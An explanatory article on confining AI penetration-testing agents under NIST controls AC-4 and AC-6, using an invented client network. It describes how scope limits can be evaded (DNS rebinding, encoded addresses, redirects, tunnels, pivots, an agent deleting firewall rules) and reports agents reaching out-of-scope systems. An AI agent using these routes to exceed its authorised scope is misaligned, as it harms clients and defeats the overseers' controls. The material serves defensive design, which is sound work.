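# Least privilege and information-flow control for AI agents that test client networks

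## The testing agent, the client's network and the two NIST controls

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, commissioned by the system's owner (the client) to find weaknesses before an attacker uses them. It goes further than a vulnerability assessment, in which a scanning program only lists probable weaknesses. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) distinguish the two by exploitation: an assessment usually runs automatically and does not exploit the weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester explores the system, mostly by hand, to find and exploit a real vulnerability. During the test, the tester guesses passwords, runs attack code and reads other people's files, which would be a crime without the client's permission.

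AI systems now do a growing part of this work. According to Happe and colleagues, specialists in 2023 mostly used chatbots to gather public information about a target or to answer questions during a test. In 2024 it became easier to connect a language model to outside programs, and many autonomous testing agents followed. Performance jumped again with the models released from about November 2025. The developers of cochise, a research prototype, reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement. The company XBOW reported success rates as high as 84.62% for its commercial agent, but it used its own benchmark, so the figure is hard to compare with other results. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced that an autonomous penetration-testing service was commercially available.

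A company that hires an AI agent to test its network is letting in software that chooses its own attacks. Restrictions separate from the agent's instructions have to keep it to the permitted targets. Two controls in the US federal security catalogue, AC-4 (information flow enforcement) and AC-6 (least privilege), describe the main kinds of restriction that can do this.

### Scope and rules of engagement

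Before a test starts, the client and tester agree on the scope: the systems, accounts, methods and times that the client has authorised. They write it into the rules of engagement, which also state which actions are forbidden and when the tester must stop. *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term as detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out a security test. Under this definition, the rules give the test team authority to conduct the defined activities "without the need for additional permissions". When an agent does the testing, nobody has to approve its individual steps within the rules, so a loosely worded rule gives it wide authority.

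*Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security company Praetorian, is one example. It lists password spraying (trying a likely password against many accounts in turn) at a maximum of one attempt per account per hour, guesses with common and vendor-supplied default credentials, and "low-volume" port scanning (probing a host to see which network services it offers). Software can enforce the hourly limit because it is a count, but someone has to choose a number before software can enforce "low-volume". A human tester interprets such terms from experience and, in doubtful cases, calls the client. A testing agent acts on its model's interpretation unless someone has turned the rule into a limit that software outside the model can apply.

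### How a testing agent works

A testing agent is an AI system that has a security-testing goal and a set of tools, and that chooses its own next action until it meets the goal or somebody stops it. It consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. (Happe and colleagues call this software a scaffold.) The two work in a loop:

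1. The harness sends the model the goal, the scope, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model returns a proposed action, for example a port scan of one particular host.
3. The harness checks the proposal against whatever rules its developers have built in. It then runs the tool or refuses.
4. The harness adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

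A single test may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Suppose the scan in step 2 shows a web server. The model may next propose fetching the login page, then trying a default password, then reading a configuration file that the password unlocks. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so nobody can list the steps beforehand. According to Happe and colleagues, one can list the possible actions of traditional testing tools, and the configuration and choice of target limit the effects of those actions.

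In this loop, the model has no connection of its own to the client's hosts. Every packet that reaches them comes from the harness or a program the harness started, so a component outside the model can inspect and refuse a request, whatever text the model has produced. Such a component is an enforcement point if every request of a given kind must pass through it. The harness can be one, but requests can bypass it if it gives the model a general command line. A single approved command can start a program that opens its own connections, and the harness may detect only the command. A firewall between the agent and the rest of the network would still detect the connections.

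Some harnesses pause for a person's approval before they run an action. Happe and colleagues credit this design with safety benefits, but they expect companies to prefer fully autonomous products and give up the oversight. They also point out that a person who hands a task to an interactive tool may not see the many steps involved. They recommend that designers build constraints into the architecture, such as a block on taking data out of the network without explicit authorisation from a human overseer.

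There is also evidence against relying on the model to keep track of its own permissions. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a systematic review in which five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers divided an attack into seven stages, starting with reconnaissance and the discovery of hosts and weaknesses. Later stages include privilege escalation (gaining more rights than the starting account has), lateral movement (getting from one host to others) and persistence (keeping access for later). Agents could handle separate stages, but between stages they often lost track of assets, credentials, sessions, routes and authorisation. On PentestEval, one benchmark in the review, the success rate across the whole chain was 31%.

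The state of the art is better than that figure suggests. In a test with several hosts, the research system Incalmo reached the target assets in 37 of 40 environments, while the strongest competing system did so in 3. But reaching the target measures attacking skill, and an agent could score well while straying outside its scope. The finding about lost authorisation matters more for restricting agents. An agent can lose track of a scope statement in its instructions as it moves between stages, but a firewall rule stays the same when that happens.

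### Where the agent sits

To test an internal network, the tester needs a starting point inside it. This is commonly a jump host, a computer in the client's network where all of the tester's connections begin. Some testers instead supply an appliance, a small physical or virtual machine that the client connects to the network. Either way, the harness runs on that machine and its tools send their traffic from there.

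The model often runs outside the client's network. Many of the strongest models are closed-weight, meaning that the vendor keeps the parameters private and sells remote access. Happe and colleagues write that autonomous penetration testing required such models until recently, because smaller models that a tester could run locally were not good enough. They cite newer research indicating that small models can achieve competitive results. A client whose priority is keeping data inside its network may soon have a practical alternative in local models, though the evidence is still early.

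When the model is remote, the agent sends scans and login attempts inward to the client's hosts and sends the record of the test outward to the vendor. That record contains whatever the tools returned, such as host names, software versions, pages of configuration and perhaps a password. The client cannot close the outward path without ending the test, because the harness needs it to get further proposals from the model.

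### An invented client network

The following client is invented, and so are all of its numbers. It serves as the running example in the later sections.

| Group of hosts | Number | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | 400 | 0 |
| Web-test hosts | 40 | 38 |
| Servers | 150 | 0 |
| Payroll hosts | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 38 |

The web-test hosts are machines where the client tries out web applications before release. The client wants these applications tested, but has authorised testing on only 38 of the 40 hosts, because a supplier owns the other two and has not agreed to an attack on them.

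The harness runs on a jump host and has one ordinary account, a login with the rights of a normal employee and no administrator rights. The model runs at a vendor's data centre, and the harness reaches it through a model gateway, a relay that forwards requests to the vendor. The harness also sends a record of its actions to a log collector. The jump host, the gateway and the collector are there for the test and do not count among the 600.

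So the agent needs to contact 40 machines: the 38 targets, the gateway and the collector. The other 562 client hosts are off limits. Suppose also that, before anyone adds a restriction, the jump host can open a connection to all 600 client hosts. The scope limit is then stated only in the rules of engagement and in the text that the harness sends to the model.

### What AC-4 and AC-6 require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually cited as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, called controls. Each control has a code. In AC-6(9), for example, AC stands for access control, and the bracketed number marks a control enhancement, an addition that strengthens the control.

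AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", requires an organisation that adopts it to enforce "approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information" within a system and between connected systems. NIST explains that flow control concerns where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information", and disregards what anyone does with the information afterwards. Its examples are mostly familiar network measures, such as blocking outside traffic that carries a forged inside address, refusing web requests that bypass the internal proxy server, and limiting transfers to another organisation according to their structure and content.

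Devices at a boundary typically enforce the control. Some filter by packet header, which shows the source and destination addresses, and others filter by message content. NIST extends the control to the traffic that networks need to operate, such as routing messages and DNS lookups, which translate names into addresses. This matters for a testing agent because a DNS lookup can carry data out of a network that blocks ordinary web traffic.

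Under AC-6, "Least Privilege", an organisation allows "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" only the authorised accesses they need for the tasks it has assigned. A privilege here is permission to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading a certain directory or restarting a certain service. The words in brackets cover a testing agent, which is a process acting on behalf of the tester. NIST also applies the principle to system processes, and has organisations consider creating additional processes, roles and accounts where these are needed to achieve least privilege. In the invented network, this favours giving the agent a separate account, which the client can limit to a few rights, over lending it an employee's account that has accumulated rights for years.

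AC-4 governs where information may travel, and AC-6 governs what access a user, or a process acting for a user, may have. Three situations in the invented network show how much the two can differ.

In the first case, the agent finds a payroll administrator's password in a file on a web-test host. AC-4 concerns whether a connection from the jump host or the web-test host can reach the payroll hosts. AC-6 concerns how much the administrator's account can access and why its password was on a test machine. If the network refuses the connection, the agent can't use the password from its current position. Otherwise, the damage depends on what the account can access.

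Suppose the agent reads a configuration file that its ordinary account has permission to read, on a host within scope. The read complies with AC-6. The harness then passes the file's contents to the model gateway, which sends them outside the company. Only a rule about information flow applies to this transfer. Withdrawing the read permission would also prevent it, but might stop the test.

In the third case, by contrast, the agent connects to one of the 38 permitted hosts and tries to delete the application's database. A filter that checks only addresses will let the command pass, so the deletion will fail only if the agent's account lacks the privilege to perform it.

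Under AC-3, a related control, an organisation must enforce the access authorisations it has approved, whatever they are. AC-6 also requires that those authorisations be no wider than the task needs.

### The policy comes from the organisation

Neither control supplies a policy. The text of AC-4 has a blank, which NIST calls an assignment, and the organisation fills it with its own flow control policies. AC-6 has no blank, but it depends on the organisation to specify which tasks it has assigned and which accesses it has authorised. Some other bodies fill in blanks for their members. FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, does this for several controls in this family, but its *Access Control (AC)* gives no assigned values or extra guidance for the base text of AC-4 or AC-6.

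A client could therefore claim to satisfy the wording of AC-4 while restricting very little. The invented client could do this by approving a flow policy that lets the jump host contact all 600 hosts and having its firewall enforce that policy. The protection depends on what the policy allows. For a penetration test, the obvious source is the rules of engagement. The list of 38 hosts becomes the flow policy, and the permitted methods become the list of privileges.

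The controls are somewhat awkward to apply to penetration tests. Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a companion volume to the catalogue, the values that an organisation puts into the blanks become a permanent part of the control, and the organisation records them in its security plan. But a penetration test may last two weeks, and the next one may have other targets. A client can handle this by writing a standing policy that refers to whatever rules of engagement are in force, though it must then update the firewall each time. *Control Baselines* also cautions that the controls in general are written at a high level of abstraction and may lack sufficient information for implementation, so someone still has to work out which device refuses which request.

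### The current release and the baselines

NIST issued the current version of the catalogue, Release 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025. According to the catalogue's web page, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the release added a control and two enhancements in the families for system acquisition and system integrity, revised one enhancement, and updated several discussions and cross-references. The listed changes do not include AC-4 or AC-6. The only entry from the access control family is AC-1, a control about writing policies and procedures, and NIST changed only its references to related controls. FedRAMP reproduces the catalogue in version 5.2.0, and its base text for AC-4 and AC-6 matches Release 5.1. An organisation that restricts a testing agent under these controls is therefore applying requirements that NIST wrote before such agents existed.

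Not every federal system has to meet AC-4 and AC-6. An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The highest rating becomes the level of the whole system, and each level has a baseline, which is a starting set of controls. NIST includes AC-4 and AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one, while AC-3 is in all three. The low baseline therefore requires an agency to enforce the accesses it has approved, but does not use these two controls to require it to keep those accesses few or restrict where information goes. FedRAMP similarly selects the two controls for its Classes C and D but not for Class B. NIST (2025) did not change the baselines in Release 5.2.0. A private company does not have to use the baselines unless it has agreed to, for instance by contract.

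If the invented client were a federal agency, it might well rate the web-test hosts as low impact, since they hold no live data, and the payroll hosts as moderate or high. If it considered only the targets, it would find no baseline requirement for AC-4 or AC-6. But the agent sits on a jump host that can reach payroll. The rating of its targets is a poor guide to the restrictions it needs, because those depend on the most sensitive system it can reach.

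Even the higher baselines are only a starting point. NIST names several conditions they do not address, including insider threats, advanced persistent threats (capable attackers who stay in a network for a long time), and communication between systems in different security domains (areas with different security policies). Where such conditions hold, NIST considers additional controls likely to be necessary. A testing agent closely imitates an attacker who has already got inside the network. If it uses a remote model, it also steadily exchanges data with a system under another company's policies. A client that adopts the moderate baseline unaltered and then lets the agent in is relying on that baseline in conditions NIST says it does not address.

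### Where NIST's work on agents stands

Control overlays are NIST's format for adapting the catalogue to a particular kind of system. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that launched NIST's AI overlay project, defines an overlay as a "fully-specified" set of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. An overlay for agents could specify the information flow control policies that AC-4 leaves blank, or at least offer guidance on what they should contain.

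NIST plans to publish such an overlay but has not yet done so. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), following an executive order of September 29, 2026, that instructs US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Only the vocabulary has changed, so "SI agent" in a recent agency document means the same as "AI agent" in an older one. NIST has not revised its earlier publications to use the new terms.

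The project proposes overlays for five use cases: single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, generative AI such as chat assistants, predictive AI, and AI developers. The only overlay document NIST lists for download on the project page is an annotated outline for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications. NIST released it as a discussion draft in January 2026 and asked for initial comments by February 13. Neither agent use case has a comparable outline.

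An agent overlay, when it comes, may also not fit testing agents closely. The use cases cover agents in general, and for most agents an attempt to use someone else's password or get around an access rule is a sign of a fault or an attack, whereas for a testing agent it may be the assigned task.

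## Limiting where the agent's traffic can go

In the invented network, nothing yet stops the jump host from connecting to hosts other than the 38 authorised ones. The client needs more than one device to enforce this limit, because each device can inspect only part of a connection.

Controls can block an agent's request at each step on its way to a host. For example, when the model proposes fetching the login page of a shop application on one of the 38 web-test hosts, the harness starts a program that looks up the address for the host's name and opens an encrypted connection to it. The packets leave the jump host, may pass through a gateway for outgoing traffic, and cross one of the client's internal firewalls before they arrive.

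### Where a connection can be refused

A check on the agent's own host has the most context, because the harness has access to the action the model proposed and a host firewall can identify the user account that opened the connection. NIST covers host firewalls under SC-7(12), part of its control on boundary protection. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in hardened environments, runs its agent as an ordinary user and uses a host firewall to block all of that user's outgoing connections except those to a proxy on the same machine. The proxy allows only 205 listed domains. The firewall rule also covers any programs that the agent's programs start. Before each run, probes check that the restrictions can't be bypassed, for example by connecting to a bare IP address or an unusual port, and then that permitted operations still work.

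This arrangement depends on the agent having no administrator rights on its own host. In the live university test described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the agent did have them. According to its prompt, it was on a jump host where it could run administrator commands without a password. The prompt also included an instruction not to touch anything outside the scope of twelve address ranges, which cover nearly 8,000 addresses if none overlap. An agent with administrator rights can delete a host firewall's rules, perhaps only while trying to fix a tool that will not connect. Withdrawing the rights may not be practical, since some scanning tools need them to build their own packets.

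The harness can also check scope in code. One design for this comes from dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*. A signed grant names the permitted hosts, address ranges and URL prefixes, the kinds of action allowed and the period of validity. The harness admits an action *a* on a target *t* only if all of these conditions hold:

- the signature is valid and the current time falls within the period;
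- the grant names this copy of the harness, and nobody is replaying an old grant;
- the pair (*t*, *a*) lies within the grant;
- the pair (*t*, *a*) also lies within the harness's local settings.

Local settings can therefore narrow the grant but never widen it. The author tested the design on their own open-source harness, NeuroSploit. It accepted a valid grant, refused an altered one and one signed with the wrong key, flagged an expired one, and dropped an unauthorised host from its local scope. But when the main target of the run lay outside the grant, the harness scanned it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed. A firewall with the same list of hosts would have refused those packets, which is a good reason to enforce the scope a second time, on another machine and with other code.

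A gateway for outgoing traffic is usually a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. It can identify the requested host and, if it can read the content, the exact page. NIST covers proxies for traffic to external networks under SC-7(8), and notes that they can block particular URLs, addresses and domain names. An agent with administrator rights on the jump host doesn't thereby control a proxy on another machine. However, a proxy handles only the protocols it supports, and a penetration test includes port scans and database logins that a web proxy can't carry. Many proxies also correct or reject malformed requests, which a tester may send on purpose. A client might therefore use a proxy only for traffic to the model and a firewall for traffic to the targets.

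The internal firewall checks every packet that crosses it, including scan packets, whichever program sent it. It compares addresses and port numbers with its rules, which the agent can't alter without breaking into the firewall. The firewall normally has no information about which name the program looked up or which account the program ran under. It also can't check traffic within a segment, a part of the network whose machines can contact one another without crossing a firewall.

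### Why the rule denies by default

SC-7(5) requires an organisation to deny network traffic by default and allow it by exception. In the example, the exceptions are an allowlist of the 40 destinations that the agent needs. The client can store the targets' names and addresses on the jump host so that the allowlist doesn't also have to include a name server.

A blocklist would need 562 entries to have the same effect inside the client's network, and it would also have to cover the internet. The greater problem is that the agent can reach any machine the blocklist omits by mistake. If the client installs an eleventh payroll host in the second week of the test, a blocklist lets the agent reach it until somebody adds it to the list, while an allowlist blocks it from the start. People tend to notice a missing allowlist entry because a legitimate test step fails, but they may not notice a missing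 blocklist entry until the agent connects to the wrong machine. A testing agent is more likely to make such a connection because it may try any address it finds in a configuration file.

NIST applies the rule to inbound traffic too, which affects what a test can find. A tester can detect some weaknesses only when the target contacts the tester. For example, an attacker may be able to make a web server fetch an address without seeing the result. To detect this, the tester runs a listening program and waits for the server to connect. The university prompt included an instruction for the agent to host such tools itself. In the invented network, the client would have to allow connections from the 38 hosts to the jump host's listener, or the agent could miss these weaknesses.

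An allowlist is less useful for a system that the agent must use but must not attack. Shah gives the example of a login portal in *How Aikido secures AI pentesting agents by design*. Aikido, which sells an AI penetration-testing service, lets its agents reach the portal to log in to the application under test, but instructs them not to attack the portal. The company calls this a soft boundary. An address rule can't distinguish a login from an attack on the same portal, so it won't stop an agent that disregards the instruction.

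Exceptions should also end when the test does. For interfaces with external telecommunications services, NIST has organisations record the need for each exception and how long it will last (SC-7(4)). A client could do the same for all 40 destinations and give each rule an expiry date. Under SC-7(18), the failure of a boundary device must not leave the system in an insecure state, so the test should stop if the firewall crashes.

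### Changing, encrypted and separate flows

Three enhancements to AC-4 deal with problems that a fixed list of addresses does not solve. NIST says that enhancements 3 to 32 mainly address cross-domain products, which are specialised equipment for moving data between systems with different security policies. It adds that these capabilities are generally not available in off-the-shelf products. A client with ordinary firewalls can apply the same ideas, but with less assurance.

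AC-4(3), on dynamic flow control, concerns rules that change with conditions. NIST's examples include changes in the threat environment and the detection of potentially harmful events. For a testing agent, the most predictable condition is time, so the firewall opens the permitted routes when the test starts and closes them when it ends. The supplier might also agree to a test of its two hosts halfway through, and the client would then add them to the permitted destinations. The firewall could also cut off the jump host after an attempt to reach payroll. An attempt to reach an unlisted destination is a better trigger than attack-like traffic, because a testing agent produces such traffic all day and a rule that reacted to it would end the test within minutes. It is also safer to let software tighten the rules by itself but require a person for every addition.

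Under AC-4(4), an organisation must prevent encrypted information from bypassing its specified flow controls. It can decrypt the information, block it, end the session or choose another method. Encrypting a web page doesn't hide the packets' destination address, so the firewall's list of 40 destinations still works, but rules that depend on content don't. If the rules of engagement permit only one application on a host, for instance, a proxy has to decrypt the requests to determine which application they concern. The jump host must then trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read every password the agent tries. NIST warns that proxies may create the potential for man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone between the two ends reads or alters the traffic.

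Tunnels are harder to restrict. If the agent has a login on a permitted host, it can open an encrypted remote session to that host and send other connections through it. The firewall in front of the jump host detects only one permitted connection. The client can block remote-login protocols to hosts where the test doesn't need them, but an agent that controls a web server can often build a tunnel inside ordinary web traffic. NIST uses "encryption" to include encoded data that the filters don't recognise, which would cover this kind of tunnel.

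AC-4(21) requires an organisation to separate different types of information flow, physically or logically. The jump host in the example has three types: attack traffic to the targets, requests to the model and records to the log collector. If all three share one route, a rule that opens the model gateway to the harness also opens it to every attack tool on the machine. The client can instead give each type its own virtual network and rules. The route to the targets would have no exit to the internet, and the route to the model would accept connections only from the harness. This works only if the harness and the attack tools run in separate environments. Shah describes such a division at Aikido, where planning happens in one environment and the tools run in another that cannot access the first one's secrets. Client data can still leave through the permitted route to the model, and limiting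 that requires rules about the data itself.

### How a correct list can admit the wrong traffic

Rules of engagement often identify hosts by name, but networks deliver packets to addresses. The address behind a name can change, for example when an administrator moves the application to another machine. An attacker who controls the name can also change its address between the harness's check and the tool's connection, which is called DNS rebinding. The harness looks up the name, finds a permitted address and approves the request. The tool then looks up the name again, gets the address of a payroll host and connects to that. Looking up the name once, checking the address and connecting to exactly that address prevents this. A firewall that filters by address would also block the payroll connection, but it would block the legitimate application after a move until someone updated the list of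 permitted addresses.

Checks on the text of a request can fail to identify its destination. The address 10.0.0.5 can be written as the number 167772165, which a simple text comparison won't match. A URL can also contain a user name before an @ sign, and a careless check may mistake a permitted name there for the host. These tricks do not affect a firewall, because the address is in standard form by the time a packet reaches it.

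Redirects can send a tool to an unapproved host even when nobody is trying to trick the agent. A web server can answer a request by telling the client program to fetch a page from another host, and many programs do so automatically, although the harness approved only the first request. Either the harness must disable automatic redirects and check each new destination, or a separate device must check every connection. Shah says that Aikido intercepts both web traffic and DNS lookups, so a redirect to an unlisted domain fails. In one case, an agent following an application's behaviour tried to reach production infrastructure, and the network layer blocked the request. This is a vendor's account of a single event, with no count of attempts or failures, but it indicates that an agent can try to reach a forbidden system during ordinary work.

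An address filter is too coarse for shared hosting, where several websites can run at one address and the server selects one by the name in the request. If a permitted shop application shares its address with another department's site, the firewall will let the agent reach both. A proxy can distinguish them by name. With encrypted traffic, however, the name visible when the connection opens may differ from the name inside the encrypted request, and some servers use the inner one. The proxy therefore has to decrypt the request to be sure which site the agent is reaching.

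A wildcard rule that allows traffic to every hostname ending in the client's domain is convenient when the client has dozens of test applications, but it also allows traffic to the payroll site if that site uses the same domain.

dos Santos includes nearly all of these cases in a list of tests that a harness should pass, along with an alias that leads to an external host, an unauthorised port and a newly discovered subdomain. The tests actually run on NeuroSploit covered the integrity of the grant and two simple cases of an unauthorised host. They did not include the redirect or the changes to DNS. The same paper reviews four other published systems and finds that none claims to enforce a signed scope, although it cautions that the missing claim does not prove that their code lacks the feature.

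### Hosts and services found during the test

Part of a tester's job is to find systems the client has forgotten. For example, the agent might read a page on the shop application and find a link to an older version on a subdomain that nobody listed.

With a fixed list of targets, the agent is not allowed to test a system it discovers that isn't on the list. It can record the system's name in its report, and the client can decide later whether to test it. This rule is predictable and simple to check, but it leaves systems the client forgot to list untested, and these are often the least well maintained.

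A person can approve the new host during the test, but they need authority from the client, because the tester can't extend its own permission. If the agent finds the subdomain at two in the morning, it may have to work on other targets until someone is available. If it finds 200 subdomains, the person may start approving them without much thought. An approval takes effect once someone changes the firewall, and that change is a case of dynamic flow control under AC-4(3).

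A third option is to have a classifier decide the clear cases. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, September 2026) proposes using a small model that doesn't generate text. Given the scope and a discovered asset, the model estimates the probability that the asset is in scope. The estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the assets that score 0.8 are in scope. In the paper's example, the scope covers all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent discovers internal-staging.example.com. The model might return 0.55, and the harness would then ask a person.

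In this example, the scope literally includes the new name because it excludes only one exact subdomain, so a simple text rule would admit the name. But the client may well have meant to exclude all staging systems. A classifier that detects such ambiguity has some value even if it never admits anything by itself.

There is no direct evidence yet that it can do this. The score of 0.55 is an illustration, and the paper reports no test on scope decisions. Its case study used the classifier to judge findings and select agents, and compared one run with the classifier and one without, against a single local application with 13 planted vulnerabilities. The calibration figures come from other tasks. They are expected calibration errors, calculated by grouping predictions by their stated probability and averaging the gap between that probability and the share that proved correct. The error is 0.246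 for Jev, a commercial model. For Laya, an open-source alternative, it is 0.466, which falls to 0.081 after a correction fitted to example data. The paper says that these figures cannot be compared with each other and that nobody has established how well they transfer to penetration testing.

A short calculation shows how demanding the scope decision is. Let *p* be the probability that the asset is in scope, *C* the cost of attacking an unauthorised system, and *r* the cost of asking a person. Admitting the asset automatically has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. This is cheaper than asking only if

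*p* > 1 − *r*/*C*.

If an unauthorised attack is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, the threshold is 0.999. This calculation adapts the paper's method for deciding whether to report a finding. An average calibration error of 0.081, even if it transferred, would give little reason to rely on the third decimal place. The calculation looks much better for automatic refusal, because a wrong refusal only means a missed target, and a person can reverse it. On present evidence, it is sensible to let the classifier reject targets that are obviously out of scope and queue the rest for the client.

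dos Santos argues that the classifier always gives the same verdict for the same input, unlike a language model that may interpret a wildcard differently from one call to the next. That makes errors repeatable, which helps with testing, but doesn't make them rarer. The paper also concedes that a hostile target could shift the probabilities through the text it returns, and calls for adversarial tests before deployment. There is a practical limit too: the English version of Laya reads only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so a long scope document would not fit.

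*ScopeJudge* (2026) takes another approach, in which a model checks each proposed command against the written instructions before it runs. In one of its cases, the agent may read helpdesk tickets but not change who owns them. The agent proposes a call to an internal page that reassigns a ticket, and the judge should refuse. A firewall would not block the call, because the host is in scope. *ScopeJudge* describes the judge's decision as an inference "that no fixed allowlist of URLs could encode in advance". That seems too strong, since a list containing only the documented pages would also block the call. However, such a list would also block every harmless undocumented page, and the agent's job includes exploring those pages. A good judge can permit that exploration without permitting everything.

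### After a pivot

Everything so far assumes that the agent's connections start from the jump host. A successful attack changes this. Suppose the agent exploits the shop application and can now run commands on the web-test host beneath it. It can pivot, using that host to open connections elsewhere. These connections carry the web-test host's address and need not pass the jump host's firewall or its proxy. Near the agent, the only visible traffic is the permitted session with the compromised host. Only the client's own segmentation, the division of its network into parts with enforced rules between them, can refuse the new connections. (NIST deals with segmentation in SC-7(21) and SC-7(29).)

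The effect can be measured on a graph in which each machine is a point and an arrow leads from one machine to another if the network permits the first to open a connection to the second. The agent's direct reach is the set of machines to which an arrow leads from the jump host. Its reach through pivots is the set of machines it can get to from the jump host by following one or more arrows.

In the invented network, five of the 38 permitted web-test hosts are already allowed to connect to two shared servers because their applications depend on those servers. Both servers are among the 150 outside the scope. The example assumes that the shared servers, the model gateway and the log collector can't open connections to other client machines, and that the web-test hosts have no other routes out of the permitted group.

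| Permitted flow | Machines added to the reach |
|---|---|
| Jump host to the permitted web-test hosts | 38 |
| Jump host to the model gateway and log collector | 2 |
| Five web-test hosts to the two shared servers | 2 |
| Total | 42 |

The agent can reach 40 hosts directly and 42 when pivots are included. Changing the jump host's rules can't remove the two extra servers unless the client also gives up testing the five web-test hosts. To remove them, the internal firewall between the two groups must refuse every connection from those five hosts to those two servers. The rule has to cover all ten combinations, because a server remains within reach if even one of the five hosts can contact it.

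The result also depends on the supplier's two hosts. If they share a segment with the permitted 38, and nothing filters traffic within that segment, an agent on any compromised test host can contact them directly, which brings the reach to 44. This traffic would not pass through the firewall between segments, so the client would need host firewalls or a separate segment for the supplier's two hosts.

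Reach is a worst-case count, because a path of arrows means only that the network would permit the connections, and the agent still has to take control of each machine along the way. But the count relies on the client's knowledge of its own rules, so the true figure can be higher if the client has forgotten a route.

The client may also be unable to apply the rule. If the five applications need the shared servers to work, cutting the connections will break the applications and spoil the test. The client could give the applications copies of the servers during the test, or permit only the port and protocol they use. With the second option, an agent can still reach the two servers, and the damage it could do there depends on what the servers allow it to do once connected.

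## Limiting which functions the agent can carry out

The firewall's list of hosts can't stop the agent from deleting a database on a permitted host, even if the rules of engagement only let it prove that an attacker could read the data. To block the deletion but allow the proof, the client needs to restrict which programs the agent can start, which actions the harness will run, and what the agent's accounts can do on that host.

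### Security functions and listed software

Four enhancements to AC-6 deal with operations. Under AC-6(1), which NIST titles "Authorize Access to Security Functions", the organisation decides who may use the functions that keep other restrictions in place, such as creating accounts, editing firewall rules and choosing which events to log. A testing agent needs none of these functions on the machines that confine it, so the invented client should name the people who may change the jump host's firewall, the harness's settings and the log collector, and leave the agent's account off the list.

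AC-6(2) requires people with access to security functions to use a non-privileged account for everything else. This is an argument against running a testing agent's whole harness as administrator just because one scanner needs special rights. The agent can read pages and write notes under a non-privileged account, while a small separate process has the right to build raw packets.

AC-6(8) stops chosen software from running with more rights than the user who starts it. Linux can run certain programs as administrator no matter who starts them. If one of these can start other programs, the agent can use it to become administrator of the jump host, so the client should look for such programs before the test.

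AC-6(10) prohibits non-privileged users from executing privileged functions. The jump host must enforce this rule against the agent. On a target, the agent's task may be to break it, because a successful privilege escalation shows that an ordinary user can execute a privileged function. The client should therefore treat a privilege escalation by the agent as a finding on a web-test host but as an emergency on the jump host.

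CM-7(5), a configuration management control, applies allowlisting to programs. The organisation lists the software that may run on a system, and the system blocks everything else. The jump host's list might contain the harness, a port scanner, a web client and a database client. An agent could not then run an attack program that it had downloaded. However, testers often write small programs during a test to exploit a weakness for which no ready-made tool exists, and the list would block those too. The list also does not limit what a permitted program can do, so an agent could use the database client to delete a table as well as read it.

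### The function gate

A function gate is an enforcement point that checks each proposed action, including its details, before the action runs. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the process into proposing, deciding and executing. In a testing harness it could work as follows:

1. The model proposes a call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as a host and a range of ports.
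2. The harness parses the call. It separates the name from the arguments, checks that each argument has the right type and puts it into a standard form.
3. The harness compares the call with a policy, which returns one of three results: permit, refuse or ask a person.
4. If the result is permit, the harness builds the real command and runs it. After a refusal, it returns an error to the model.
5. The harness records the call, the result and the rule that produced it.

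Bhattarai and Vu insist that no language model take part in the gate's decision about whether an action may run. Hostile text can then change what the model proposes but not how the gate responds. They state as a theorem that if the decision procedure is correct and every action passes through it, no output from the model can make a refused action run. This nearly restates the conditions, and the hard part is meeting them. Even a gate that meets them will enforce a badly written policy.

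Suppose the client gives the agent five narrow tools and writes this policy:

- Refuse every deletion of data.
- Permit a port scan if the host is one of the 38 targets and the rate is at most 100 packets per second.
- Permit a login attempt on a target if nobody has tried that account within the past hour.
- Permit a proof of a database flaw on a target if the query is on a fixed list of harmless ones.
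- Ask a person before changing any setting on a target.
- Refuse everything else.

The agent is working on the shop application and proposes five calls.

| Proposed call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the shop's host at 50 packets per second | Permit | The host is a target and the rate is within the limit |
| Log in as "admin" with a default password | Refuse | The agent tried this account 20 minutes ago |
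| Prove a flaw in the search page by reading the database's version number | Permit | The host is a target and the query is on the list |
| Turn on debug mode to get fuller error messages | Ask | Every change to a setting needs a person's approval |
| Delete the test orders that the agent created earlier | Refuse | The policy forbids all deletion |

The harness refused the login because of an hourly limit, which it can enforce only by keeping a record of earlier attempts on each account. Refusing the deletion was arguably a mistake, since the agent was only trying to remove records it had created. The client could add an exception for such records, but the harness would then need a reliable way to identify them. Having a person remove them afterwards is simpler.

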